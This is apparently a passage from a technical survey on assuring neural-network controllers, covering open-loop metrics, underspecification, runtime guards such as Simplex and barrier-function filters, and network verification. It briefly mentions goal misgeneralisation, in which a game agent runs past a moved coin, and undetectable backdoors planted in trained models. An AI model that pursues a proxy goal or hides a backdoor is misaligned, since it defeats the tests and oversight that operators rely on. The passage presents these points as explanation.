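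*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) reports an even weaker correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores in simulation than earlier studies had found. A measure that also uses the model's uncertainty, to pick out events likely to cause errors once the model is driving, improved the correlation by over 13%. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which the best of 20 learned controllers succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Better open-loop scores didn't reliably lead to better results in that test.

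Open-loop error is still useful in some settings. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work at the self-driving company Waymo that found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rates follow a regular curve as developers add data and computing power within one family of designs. The relationship does not hold between different designs.

Output error may also be a poor guide to behavior when comparing versions of a single design. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites robomimic, a study of robot controllers in which choosing the saved version with the lowest validation loss could make the robot perform 50 to 100% worse than choosing the best version. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot, longer training on recordings gave the lowest open-loop error among the variants in its group. It also caused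 the largest increase in runs that scored zero because the car was at fault, although the change in overall score was too small to be conclusive. The Waymo finding is about scaling up data and computing power, so it doesn't contradict these results, but it is little help in choosing which version to install.

An average error can hide poor performance on the part of the task that matters most, such as turns in driving. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) trained a controller in a driving simulator on data in which turns made up only 5–6% of the examples. By the end of training, the error was about twice as high on right turns and 2.6 times as high on left turns as on straight roads. With those proportions, turns contribute only about an eighth of the total error. For the final *Lao Siji* controller, 80 scenes with turns accounted for half of the score lost in closed-loop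 driving.

### Equal scores, different networks

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, can affect which network the engineers get.

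D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images didn't reliably predict which networks would be most accurate on corrupted ones. Pairs of networks gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary images of a set of object types, and on 50.9% of images from a separate collection that shows the same types of object in unusual settings.

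Another experiment used ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again identical except for their random starting values. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for each familiar camera type, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

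With underspecification, the training data allow both good and bad solutions, and the engineers may get either. The bear classifier that relied on snow had a different problem. If snow appears in nearly every bear picture and helps to predict the label, most networks trained on those pictures will probably use it and fail in the same way. To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests on the changes that matter in service. For the runway network, a team could train ten copies with different seeds and compare their keypoints on hazy images. Wide disagreement would show that the training data didn't determine how the network handles haze. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all ten could share the same mistake.

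These experiments used classifiers, but trained agents have a similar problem, known as goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to bring about an outcome that matched the intended one only during training. In one video-game experiment, the coin that earned the reward was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Its training returns gave no sign of this, because running to the end had always earned the coin's reward too.

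Deliberate tampering can be even harder to find. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of input–output testing will reveal.

### High average returns with persistent failures

Controllers can also fail badly on the task they were trained for. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for such failures in two standard reinforcement learning benchmarks. In the first, a motor must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. At each step, the controller loses points equal to the square of the angle from upright, plus small penalties for speed and effort. The return is the total over a run, so the best possible is zero.

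They trained a deep network by reinforcement learning, then derived simpler controllers from it. One was a network with ten neurons, and the others were short algebraic formulas fitted to the deep network's behaviour and tuned for high returns. They also tested a formula that other researchers had published. They then used an evolutionary search to look for starting states that led to the worst runs.

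The simulator advances in steps of 0.05 seconds. In training, it updated the pendulum's velocity first and used the new velocity to update the angle. Cyranka and colleagues also tried a rule that updates the angle using the old velocity. Both rules approximate the same physics, so a sound controller should work with either.

| Controller | Average return, training simulator | Average return, other update rule | Worst return found, training simulator |
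|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −927 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −874 |
| New formulas | −165 and −207 | −659 and −604 | −9,870 |

The averages come from 100 runs of 200 steps, and the worst returns come from runs of 1,000 steps. The extra length doesn't explain the differences, because a pendulum that has settled upright loses almost nothing in each further step. On the training simulator, the published formula has nearly the same average return as the deep network, but its worst run is twice as bad. The return of −9,870 averages a loss of 9.87 points per step, the same as for a pendulum that hangs straight down without moving for the whole run.

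A bad simulated run could be an artefact of rounding, so Cyranka and colleagues proved that these trajectories exist. They call a trajectory persistent if it stays at least a set distance from the target throughout the run. The worst kind is a periodic orbit, which repeats for ever. If *g* is the function that takes the closed loop from one state to the next, an orbit of *m* steps is a list of states that satisfies

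*x*₂ = *g*(*x*₁), *x*₃ = *g*(*x*₂), …, *x*₁ = *g*(*x*ₘ),

where the last equation allows for whole turns of the pendulum. The search supplies a list that nearly satisfies these equations. A version of Newton's method then defines a map that improves any approximate solution. If the map contracts a small region around the list into itself, a theorem by Banach guarantees exactly one true solution in that region. To check this rigorously, the program uses interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a pair of limits that certainly contain it, rounding included.

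One of the new formulas has a proven periodic orbit on the exact simulator used in training. On this orbit, the pendulum never settles and the controller loses at least 0.18 points at every step. The proofs for the published formula and the other new one use a different update rule or time step. One orbit of the published formula lasts 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds, under the other update rule. Some proofs use much smaller time steps than training did. Smaller steps follow the real motion of a pendulum more closely, so these failures are arguably more worrying than the ones at the original step size.

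The second benchmark is a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. Its score depends on the angle of the pole, and a run ends if the cart goes too far. Cyranka and colleagues switched off this ending and also penalised speed. Under a changed update rule, one formula kept the pole almost upright while the cart moved away faster and faster. The deep network did much better at the original time step, where they proved only that it can keep oscillating slightly around upright. When they halved the time step, their search found runaway trajectories for the deep network too.

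In these tests, the simpler controllers generally had more and worse persistent failures. The paper's data and later discussion support this, although its introduction mistakenly states the reverse, that robustness falls as the number of parameters grows. The study covers only two small benchmarks and a handful of controllers, so it can't establish a general rule. Most of the simple controllers were also approximations of a deep network, so the approximation, rather than their size, may have caused the failures. Still, neither the published formula, which is readable and fits on one line, nor its average return revealed the orbits.

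### Is bounded behaviour enough?

One reply to all these examples is that safety may require only a limit on behaviour. The scalar plant ends up within 0.07 of its target under any controller whose error never exceeds 0.05. Fifty networks with different seeds could all be acceptable even if each worked differently inside. On this view, engineers should try to establish the limit and don't need to explain the mechanism.

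Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, develop this idea for more realistic plants. They compare the learned loop with a trusted reference loop that starts in the same state, and derive worst-case limits on how far apart the outputs of the two can drift. Let *y* be the output of the learned loop, *ŷ* that of the reference loop, π the network and π\* the reference controller. The difference between their commands is

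π(*y*) − π\*(*ŷ*) = [π(*y*) − π(*ŷ*)] + [π(*ŷ*) − π\*(*ŷ*)].

The first bracket depends on how steeply the network's output changes between the two loops, and the second is the network's error on the reference loop's own path. For the scalar plant, if the network's slope always lies between −1.7 and −0.7, any gap between the loops shrinks by at least half at each step before new error is added. If the error along the reference path is also at most 0.05, the gap stays below 0.1 in the long run. The stuck controller has a slope of −0.2 in its faulty interval, so gaps there don't shrink. Zenati and colleagues' full method also allows for uncertainty about the plant, and they applied it to a robot arm and a simulated Apollo lander.

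The reply is sound when engineers can establish such a limit and the reference is safe. It doesn't support an argument from average error or average return, because the stuck controller and the pendulum formulas both had good averages. For the advisory network, engineers have a table to compare with and only a few inputs to cover. The runway network has no such table, and engineers would have to establish a limit on keypoint error for every image the camera could take within the network's operational design domain.

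A project described on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, aims to guarantee error limits for networks that estimate state from camera or lidar data. One approach uses monotone networks, whose outputs never fall when an input rises. The errors at known points can then put a limit on the errors between them, but these networks are harder to train. The other adds a supervisor that works out the vehicle's position by comparing lidar scans and overrides the network when necessary to keep the error within the limit.

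## What does a runtime guard on the outputs guarantee?

With a good guard in place, such as that supervisor, engineers only have to show that the plant stays safe whatever the network outputs. This can be much easier than showing that the network's error is always small.

A common design for guards is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for safely updating control software while the system was running. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of learned agents for engineering and operations, credits the design to Sha (2001) and traces its spread into flight control and spacecraft. Aerospace engineers usually call this approach run-time assurance.

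### How Simplex works

A Simplex system contains two controllers and a switch. The learned controller performs well but comes with no guarantee. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have verified, often at some cost in performance. The switch, also called the decision module, chooses between them. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it monitors both the state of the plant and the commands that the learned controller proposes. One control cycle can then run as follows:

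1. Sensors measure the state of the plant.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module works out which states the plant could reach by the next cycle if that command went ahead.
4. If the fallback could still keep the plant safe from every one of those states, the command goes to the actuators. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

Some guards check only the state of the plant, not the proposed command. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) points out that this gives the learned controller the most freedom, because the guard intervenes at the last possible moment. This approach suits plants that change slowly. A guard that checks commands can stop a bad one before it has any effect, but it will also discard commands that break its rules even when they are better than anything a conventional controller would do.

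### Why the fallback defines the safe set

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The learned controller issues a new command every 0.1 seconds and can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s². The fallback is to brake at 6 m/s².

The guard has to keep the car in states from which it can still stop before the obstacle. A car braking at 6 m/s² from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/12 to stop, so the protected set contains the states in which the distance *d* to the obstacle is at least *v*²/12. At 20 m/s, that is 33.3 m. A guard that counted the car as safe until it touched the obstacle would do nothing at 10 m, when a crash at that speed is already unavoidable. As the car brakes from a state in the protected set, the distance left and the distance needed shrink by the same amount, so the car stops in time. Control engineers call such a set invariant under the fallback,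 meaning that a plant that starts in the set stays in it for as long as the fallback is in control.

The guard must also allow for one more cycle of the learned controller, which might spend it accelerating as hard as it can. In 0.1 seconds the car would then cover 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s, and it would need another 34.0 m to stop:

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² + 20.2²/12 ≈ 36.0 m.

The guard therefore permits another cycle only if the obstacle is at least 36 m away. If the car is in the safe set at the start of a cycle, it is still there at the end, so it remains there in every later cycle. This holds whatever the learned controller does, as long as acceleration stays within the limit.

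Sprague and Ögren (2018) prove a general version in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*. Their fallback drives the plant into an inner region and then returns control to the learned controller. The fallback must be safe from every state within some distance *D* of that region, where *D* is longer than any step the plant can take in one cycle under the learned controller. The plant then can't jump past the zone where the fallback works, whatever learned controller the engineers install.

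A plant can stay safe and never reach its goal. The stuck controller from the scalar example holds its plant about two units from the target forever, and a guard that only has to keep the plant within three units would never intervene. Sprague and Ögren deal with this by adding a time limit and a third controller. If the learned controller hasn't reached the goal by the limit, a conventional controller that is certain to reach it permanently replaces the learned one.

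That conventional controller and the fallback could work against each other, with one repeatedly approaching a boundary and the other pushing the plant back. To avoid this, Sprague and Ögren give the fallback two thresholds. It takes over when the plant crosses an outer boundary, and hands control back only when the plant has reached a smaller region from which the conventional controller is sure to succeed. They illustrate this with a cart that has to swing a pole upright.

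### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the whole command at once. A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the plant safe, and the usual way to build one is with a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the plant's state *x* that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, so it measures how much margin is left. For a plant whose state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* under the command *u*, the filter requires

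∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −γ*h*(*x*).

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but can shrink only more slowly as it gets smaller, and at *h* = 0 it cannot shrink at all. Therefore *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)e^(−γ*t*), which never becomes negative.

The learned controller proposes a command *u*₀, and the filter sends the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to the inequality and the actuators' limits. If *u*₀ already meets both conditions, the filter sends it unchanged.

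For the car, *h* = *d* − *v*²/12. The distance falls at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *a*, the commanded acceleration. The inequality becomes −*v* − *va*/6 ≥ −γ*h*, or

*a* ≤ 6(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

With γ = 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s gets these limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
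| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

If the learned controller outputs 2 m/s² at 50 m, the filter changes this to −1 m/s². It would pass on an output of −3 m/s² unchanged. A larger γ delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With γ = 5, the car could still accelerate at 2 m/s² until it was 38.7 m away, and the filter would require full braking about five metres later.

The inequality is useful only if the plant always has some command that satisfies it. Here it does, because braking at 6 m/s² keeps *h* constant. The function *h* has to account for the car's braking ability, as the Simplex guard does. If the engineers had chosen *h* = *d*, its rate of change would be −*v*, which doesn't depend on the acceleration, so the filter couldn't enforce the inequality by adjusting the acceleration.

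The mathematics also assumes that the command can change at any instant. A car that holds each command for 0.1 seconds harmlessly loses about a tenth of its margin per cycle at 20 m/s and γ = 1. But if the car starts from rest almost touching the obstacle, it could overrun the limit by about a centimetre, so engineers add a small allowance.

### What the guarantee covers

If the distance sensor reads 10% too high, a reading of 36.1 m means that the obstacle is really 32.8 m away. The Simplex guard permits another cycle, although the car already needs 33.3 m to stop. If the learned controller accelerates during that cycle and the guard brakes in the next, the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The car would have hit the obstacle even if it had braked immediately, so the learned controller didn't cause the collision.

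Engineers who can show that the sensor never reads more than 10% too high can raise the threshold to a reading of 39.6 m. They also have to be right about how quickly the car can decelerate. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the threshold would have to be 53 m even with a perfect sensor.

A runtime guard's guarantee is about the whole system, and it holds only under a model of the plant and a bound on the error in the estimated state. Winther and Fredriksen divide it into three claims. The guard must detect that the plant is leaving its limits and transfer control to the fallback before the plant becomes unsafe. The fallback must be able to avoid an unsafe state from wherever it takes over. Neither the learned controller nor the guard may cause the fallback to fail, as could happen if the controller used up all the computing time on a processor it shared with the fallback.

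*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a Simplex guard the run-time layer of a larger scheme. The guard depends on tests, which reveal ways the system can fail and help calibrate the guard's thresholds, and on formal verification, which supplies the constraints the guard enforces.

The guarantee shows almost nothing about the learned controller itself. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, notes that if limits make every possible output safe, a random number generator in the controller's place would be safe too. The braking guard would just as reliably keep a car driven by random accelerations from hitting the obstacle. NCC Group concludes that engineers must separately justify using a learned component instead of a conventional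 one.

The guard's log of interventions provides some evidence about the learned controller. If the system runs for 3,000 hours without an intervention, the rule from failure-free testing bounds the intervention rate at one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence, as long as conditions stay the same. An engineer can combine such a rate with the guard's failure probability to estimate the risk for the whole system. But the stuck controller's log would also show no interventions, and an intervention doesn't prove that the learned controller was about to cause an accident, because nobody sees what it would have done next.

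Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend monitoring lesser limits, which they call safety performance indicators. For example, a self-driving car might be meant to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often breaks this limit, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the problem is more likely to be in the design or the safety case. These measurements can give a warning long before the guard against collisions has to act.

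### Taxiing and collision avoidance

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) studies an unmanned aircraft that taxis using a camera on its wing. The camera feeds colour images of 360 × 200 pixels to a network with roughly 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle between the two, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers such an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk in poor visibility. It lists a controller malfunction and centreline markings that the camera can't see among the possible causes of the aircraft running off the side of the runway.

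The natural fallback is to stop, but the aircraft can drift sideways while braking, so the safe set is smaller than the runway. At 25 knots, or 12.9 m/s, an aircraft that has turned 5° away from the centreline moves sideways at 1.1 m/s. If it can brake at 2 m/s² on the wet surface, it needs 41 m to stop and drifts another 3.6 m towards the edge. In this case, a guard has to intervene while the aircraft is still at least 3.6 m from the edge. The guard also needs its own measurement of the aircraft's position.

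*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work by Cofer and colleagues on run-time assurance for learned taxiing and their flight test of a guarded collision-avoidance network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) shows how such a collision-avoidance system works. The test aircraft receives the position of a second aircraft acting as the intruder. After an alert, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each produce an avoidance plan. The guard predicts the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, then assesses the plans and selects one.

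Cofer lists scenarios with different encounter geometries, a moving patch of bad weather and a deliberately defective network. The defective network is an especially good test, since a guard is supposed to work whatever the network does. However, the slides include no success rates, and a guard that handles one defect won't necessarily handle another. This guard also checks only a certain time ahead. A plan could keep the aircraft apart for that long and then leave them with no safe way to continue, a problem that an invariant safe set avoids. In one listed scenario, the system replans to extend the period assessed.

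### Handing control back

In the traditional form of Simplex, the fallback keeps control permanently after the guard intervenes. That makes sense for a flight test but is wasteful in a system that has to keep working. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) let the guard return control to the neural network after an intervention. They also retrain the network while the system is running, to make it less likely to propose unsafe commands. They applied the design to an artificial pancreas and to a rover that has to cross a field of obstacles to reach a target.

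Retraining in service would normally undermine a safety case, because the component changes after engineers have examined it. Winther and Fredriksen argue that with a guard in place, it doesn't matter whether the learned controller keeps changing, because they treat it as a black box anyway. NCC Group would allow continuous learning only where the system can tolerate any future behaviour of the learned component. A guard that meets all three of Winther and Fredriksen's claims arguably satisfies that condition. But the log of interventions loses some of its value after every update, because some of its entries come from an earlier version of the network.

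### When the guard itself needs learned perception

The braking guard needs only one distance, which a radar can measure. In city traffic, a guard may need to locate pedestrians, predict their movements and read traffic lights, and engineers have no well-assured way to do that without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two models that any guard needs, a local model of what is currently around the vehicle and a domain model of how those things move. People can write the domain model from physics, but the local model comes from perception. If a learned network fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same local model won't protect that pedestrian.

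Perception failed in the fatal collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected the woman, who was walking a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds the system classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a vehicle again and then as a bicycle. Because the label kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. A guard that relied on that output would not have helped, even with perfect rules for avoiding pedestrians.

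Winther and Fredriksen are more optimistic about conventional sensors. They suggest that a car could follow a cable buried in the road to stay in its lane, and use lidar or radar with simple rules to avoid collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that an emergency braking system can serve as a guard, but they don't think it covers enough. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. Some hazards don't involve the car in a collision. For example, San Francisco has reported dozens of cases of robotaxis obstructing emergency services.

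The disagreement seems to depend largely on where the vehicle drives. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves propose changing the task where possible, for example by running an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track so that a simple guard is enough. Designers rarely have that option on a public street.

### Diversity, layers and narrower domains

One answer is to give the guard its own perception system, with different sensors, design or training data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), part of a line of work that extends the Simplex idea from control to perception, explains that identical copies of a learned component tend to share faults, so the second system should use a different algorithm or type of sensor. Nuclear engineers have the same worry about conventional software. *GURU* cites operating experience in which faults common to every copy were the main concern and diverse designs were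 the established defence.

The guard's perception can also be simpler than the main system's, which has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict what each will do. A guard could treat both as unidentified objects and keep a generous distance from them. Bloomfield and Rushby find this plausible but say it is hard to show that the simpler system is more trustworthy. They also warn against multiplying the failure probabilities of two diverse systems, because the systems may not fail independently, just as separately written programs may not. Diversity usually helps, but nobody can say how much it helps in a particular case.

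Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use diverse learned systems to reduce how often a conventional guard has to act, and rely on the guard for the strong claim. They take the idea from nuclear power. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within a safe range while it keeps running, and a shutdown system stops the plant if it crosses safety limits. Only the shutdown system has to be reliable enough to meet the plant's safety target. The limitation system is useful because it prevents some emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

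In a car, the main system might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. An emergency braking system would detect an unidentified obstacle at close range and brake hard. A learned safety system between the two could detect the unidentified obstacle earlier and change lanes, with the emergency braking system still available if the learned system fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose using several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. In dense traffic, radar and emergency braking might work well. On a motorway, a camera with conventional image processing could look further ahead, and the guard could simply reduce the speed. Each guard would have an easier task and raise fewer false alarms.

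Engineers also have to assure the component that decides which guard applies. Bloomfield and Rushby think its job may be simple enough for them to do so. NCC Group's discussion of operating conditions suggests that this will vary with the condition being checked. Checking that a speed lies within a range is easy, but working out from an image whether the lighting is good enough may be beyond current technology. In such cases, NCC Group suggests restricting operation to conditions that a monitor can check, or changing the surroundings, for instance by installing more lights.

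### False alarms and crude interventions

Every allowance that makes a guard safer also makes it intervene more often. The braking guard would need a threshold of 58 m to cover both the 10% sensor error and the wet road. On a dry road with an accurate sensor, 36 m would be enough, so with the 58 m threshold the car would brake for many obstacles that posed no immediate danger. Hard braking can also cause accidents, since the car behind may not stop in time.

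The learned controller has to take the guard into account. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system correctly judges a manoeuvre to be safe, but has to choose a worse one because the first would set off the emergency brake. They conclude that engineers have to design the controller and the guard together, even though the safety argument depends on keeping them different.

A more hopeful view is that a small set of simple guards could be enough, provided engineers can show that the guards will always select the right response. Accidents can develop in many ways, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve.

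Winther and Fredriksen regard false alarms as a reliability problem if an independent trip system already protects the plant, because a learned controller that performed badly would then cause unnecessary shutdowns but no accident. To limit the shutdowns, they would keep the old control software and add a monitor that returns control to it when the learned controller is driving the plant towards a trip. This monitor needs much less rigorous evidence than the trip system, because its failure would cost money but wouldn't endanger anyone. The safety case then has to show only that the new components can't interfere with the trip system.

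### Wrong outputs that look right

A guard that checks only whether outputs are reasonable will pass many wrong ones. For example, the runway network might shift all four keypoints by the same few pixels. The keypoints would still form a runway of the right shape and give a plausible aircraft position, but that position could be hundreds of metres from the true one. NCC Group acknowledges that wrong but highly plausible outputs are difficult to detect.

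This matters less when the learned component issues commands. The braking guard only needs to check whether the car can still stop after carrying out the command, not whether the acceleration is the best one. But when the learned component supplies an estimate, the guard has to compare it with an independent source. On a landing approach, that could be satellite navigation or a radio altimeter, though each has its own errors and failures.

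Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. NCC Group gives the examples of a design that engineers can analyse with conventional software and a planned series of actions that they can test first on a simulated copy of the plant. A learned component can then fail often and still be useful, as long as the check identifies good outputs. But a controller that issues ten commands a second doesn't have time for such a check before each action, and a check that uses a simulation is only as good as that simulation.

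### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

Runtime guards work best when the plant has a safe state that it can reach with simple equipment. A car or a taxiing aircraft can usually stop. An aircraft on a landing approach can't stop, but it can climb away and try again without seeing the runway, provided it has enough height, fuel and engine power.

NCC Group doubts that this will often be the case. Engineers tend to use a learned component because no conventional system can do the job, so they are unlikely to have a conventional backup. NCC Group expects that the system will usually hand over to a person. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, questions whether people who have only monitored a system for a long time will be able to step in, or even keep the skills to do so. Shutting down can also be demanding. Bloomfield and Rushby, citing Fukushima, note that a complete reactor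 shutdown may need expert operators as well as automatic systems.

This objection mainly limits where guards can be used. If engineers can't identify a fallback that keeps the plant safe when it starts from any state in some set, they have no invariant set to protect, and the guard can't guarantee safety. They then have to rely more on evidence about the learned component, or leave the component out.

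### Confining a controller in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers can also restrict what a learned controller observes and affects. Bye discusses a controller from the chemical industry that learned to regulate the level of a tank where a classic controller couldn't be used. It reportedly worked perfectly once trained. He suggests that engineers might be able to trust such a controller in a nuclear plant if they limited its inputs and outputs.

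Testing is far more informative when the controller is confined to a few inputs. Suppose it has no memory and reads only the tank level and the position of one valve, each to one part in a thousand. It can receive only a million different inputs, so a computer can try them all and find the worst-case output error against any reference the engineers choose. The engineers still need to examine how the tank behaves over time under those outputs.

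Limits on the output reduce the harm that a wrong command can do and give other systems time to respond. If the valve can pass at most 0.02 m³ of water per second and the tank has 10 m³ of free space, the tank takes more than eight minutes to overflow, even when the controller holds the valve fully open. That gives a conventional level switch plenty of time to close a second valve. NCC Group mentions a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening beyond a certain flow rate, but expects that engineers will be able to show that every possible output is safe only when the outputs are simple or the system is physically constrained.

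Bye relates confinement to three questions that define risk in the nuclear industry: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. He thinks we can answer the first two for a small controller with confinement and testing, and that backup safety systems address the third. He doesn't extend the argument to those safety systems, where the industry still relies on diversity, analogue backups and formal methods, and has been wary even of ordinary digital equipment.

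He also does not say how anyone would establish that a controller is confined. A controller and its backup may look separate but share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance procedure, so a single fault could disable both. Confinement is also of little use for the runway network, whose input is an entire image.

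## What can be proved about a trained network and the system it controls?

A computer can test a tightly confined controller on all of its million inputs, but the advisory network takes five continuous inputs, so no number of runs can cover every possible value. Verification uses a mathematical proof instead. An engineer states an input–output property, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for all of them. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the property is true. If it runs out of time, the engineer still doesn't know whether the property holds.

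### Bounds and cases

A ReLU network is piecewise linear because each node either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For any fixed choice of which nodes pass their input on, the network is a linear formula, and standard algorithms quickly find the largest value of a linear formula over a box of inputs. Checking every combination is difficult because a network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰, although many never occur.

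Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. In its simplest form, bound propagation starts with the range of each input and works out a range for every node, layer by layer. Take a network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, that computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Each node outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. That range is correct but loose, because *y* is the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1. The calculation treats the two outputs as independent, but both depend on the same *x* and can't both be positive.

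Splitting the problem at zero gives the exact answer. If *x* is zero or more, the second node outputs 0 and the first outputs *x*, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. If *x* is zero or less, the nodes swap roles and the range is the same. The two cases cover every input, so the range of *y* is 0 to 1.

Better verifiers carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. If a node's input *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, a straight line lies above the ReLU function over that range:

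ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

In the example, this gives ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1 without any splitting.

Linear bounds aren't always enough. On the same inputs, *w* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5) rises to 0.5 and stays there, but the best straight-line bounds on the two nodes only prove that *w* never exceeds 0.75. To prove that *w* never exceeds 0.6, the verifier only has to split on the first node. If *x* ≤ 0, both nodes output zero. If *x* ≥ 0, the first node outputs exactly *x* and the second outputs at least *x* − 0.5, so *w* is at most 0.5.

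This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. Every split can double the number of cases, but tighter bounds reduce how many the verifier has to examine. When a network has only a few inputs, the verifier can cut the box of inputs into smaller boxes instead of splitting on nodes, but an image has far too many pixels for this.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex treats the value entering a node and the value leaving it as separate variables, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule.

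Suppose the algorithm is searching for an input to the absolute-value network that gives *y* ≥ 1.5. If the ReLU rule is ignored, *x* = 0 with node outputs of 1 and 0.5 satisfies every linear constraint. But both nodes should output zero at *x* = 0, so the algorithm changes the values to correct one node, which may introduce an error at the other. If these corrections don't settle the question, the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0. In the first case, the second node outputs zero and the first at most 1, so *y* can't reach 1.5. The same limit holds in the second case, so there is no counterexample.

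With Reluplex, many nodes never need to be split into separate cases. A general-purpose solver that considers both options for every node must check a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of nodes, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls Reluplex sound and complete. A sound verifier never declares a false property true, and a complete one always reaches an answer given enough time. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

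### The properties of ACAS Xu

The test case was the early ACAS Xu prototype, which uses 45 networks in place of a rule table about a thousand times their size. Each network has six layers of 50 nodes and covers one combination of previous advisory (five possibilities) and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). The network scores each possible advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

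Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One of them requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network commands a turn. Such a property covers infinitely many situations, and a proof rules out exceptions that random tests can miss. The proofs took between seconds and days, and some attempts didn't finish.

These questions have since become easy for verification tools to answer. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on 186 of them, with four of the properties applied to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. Three tools answered every question within a limit of 116 seconds. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Whether a failure is dangerous depends on what the property requires and whether its authors meant it for that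 network.

### From one output to a whole encounter

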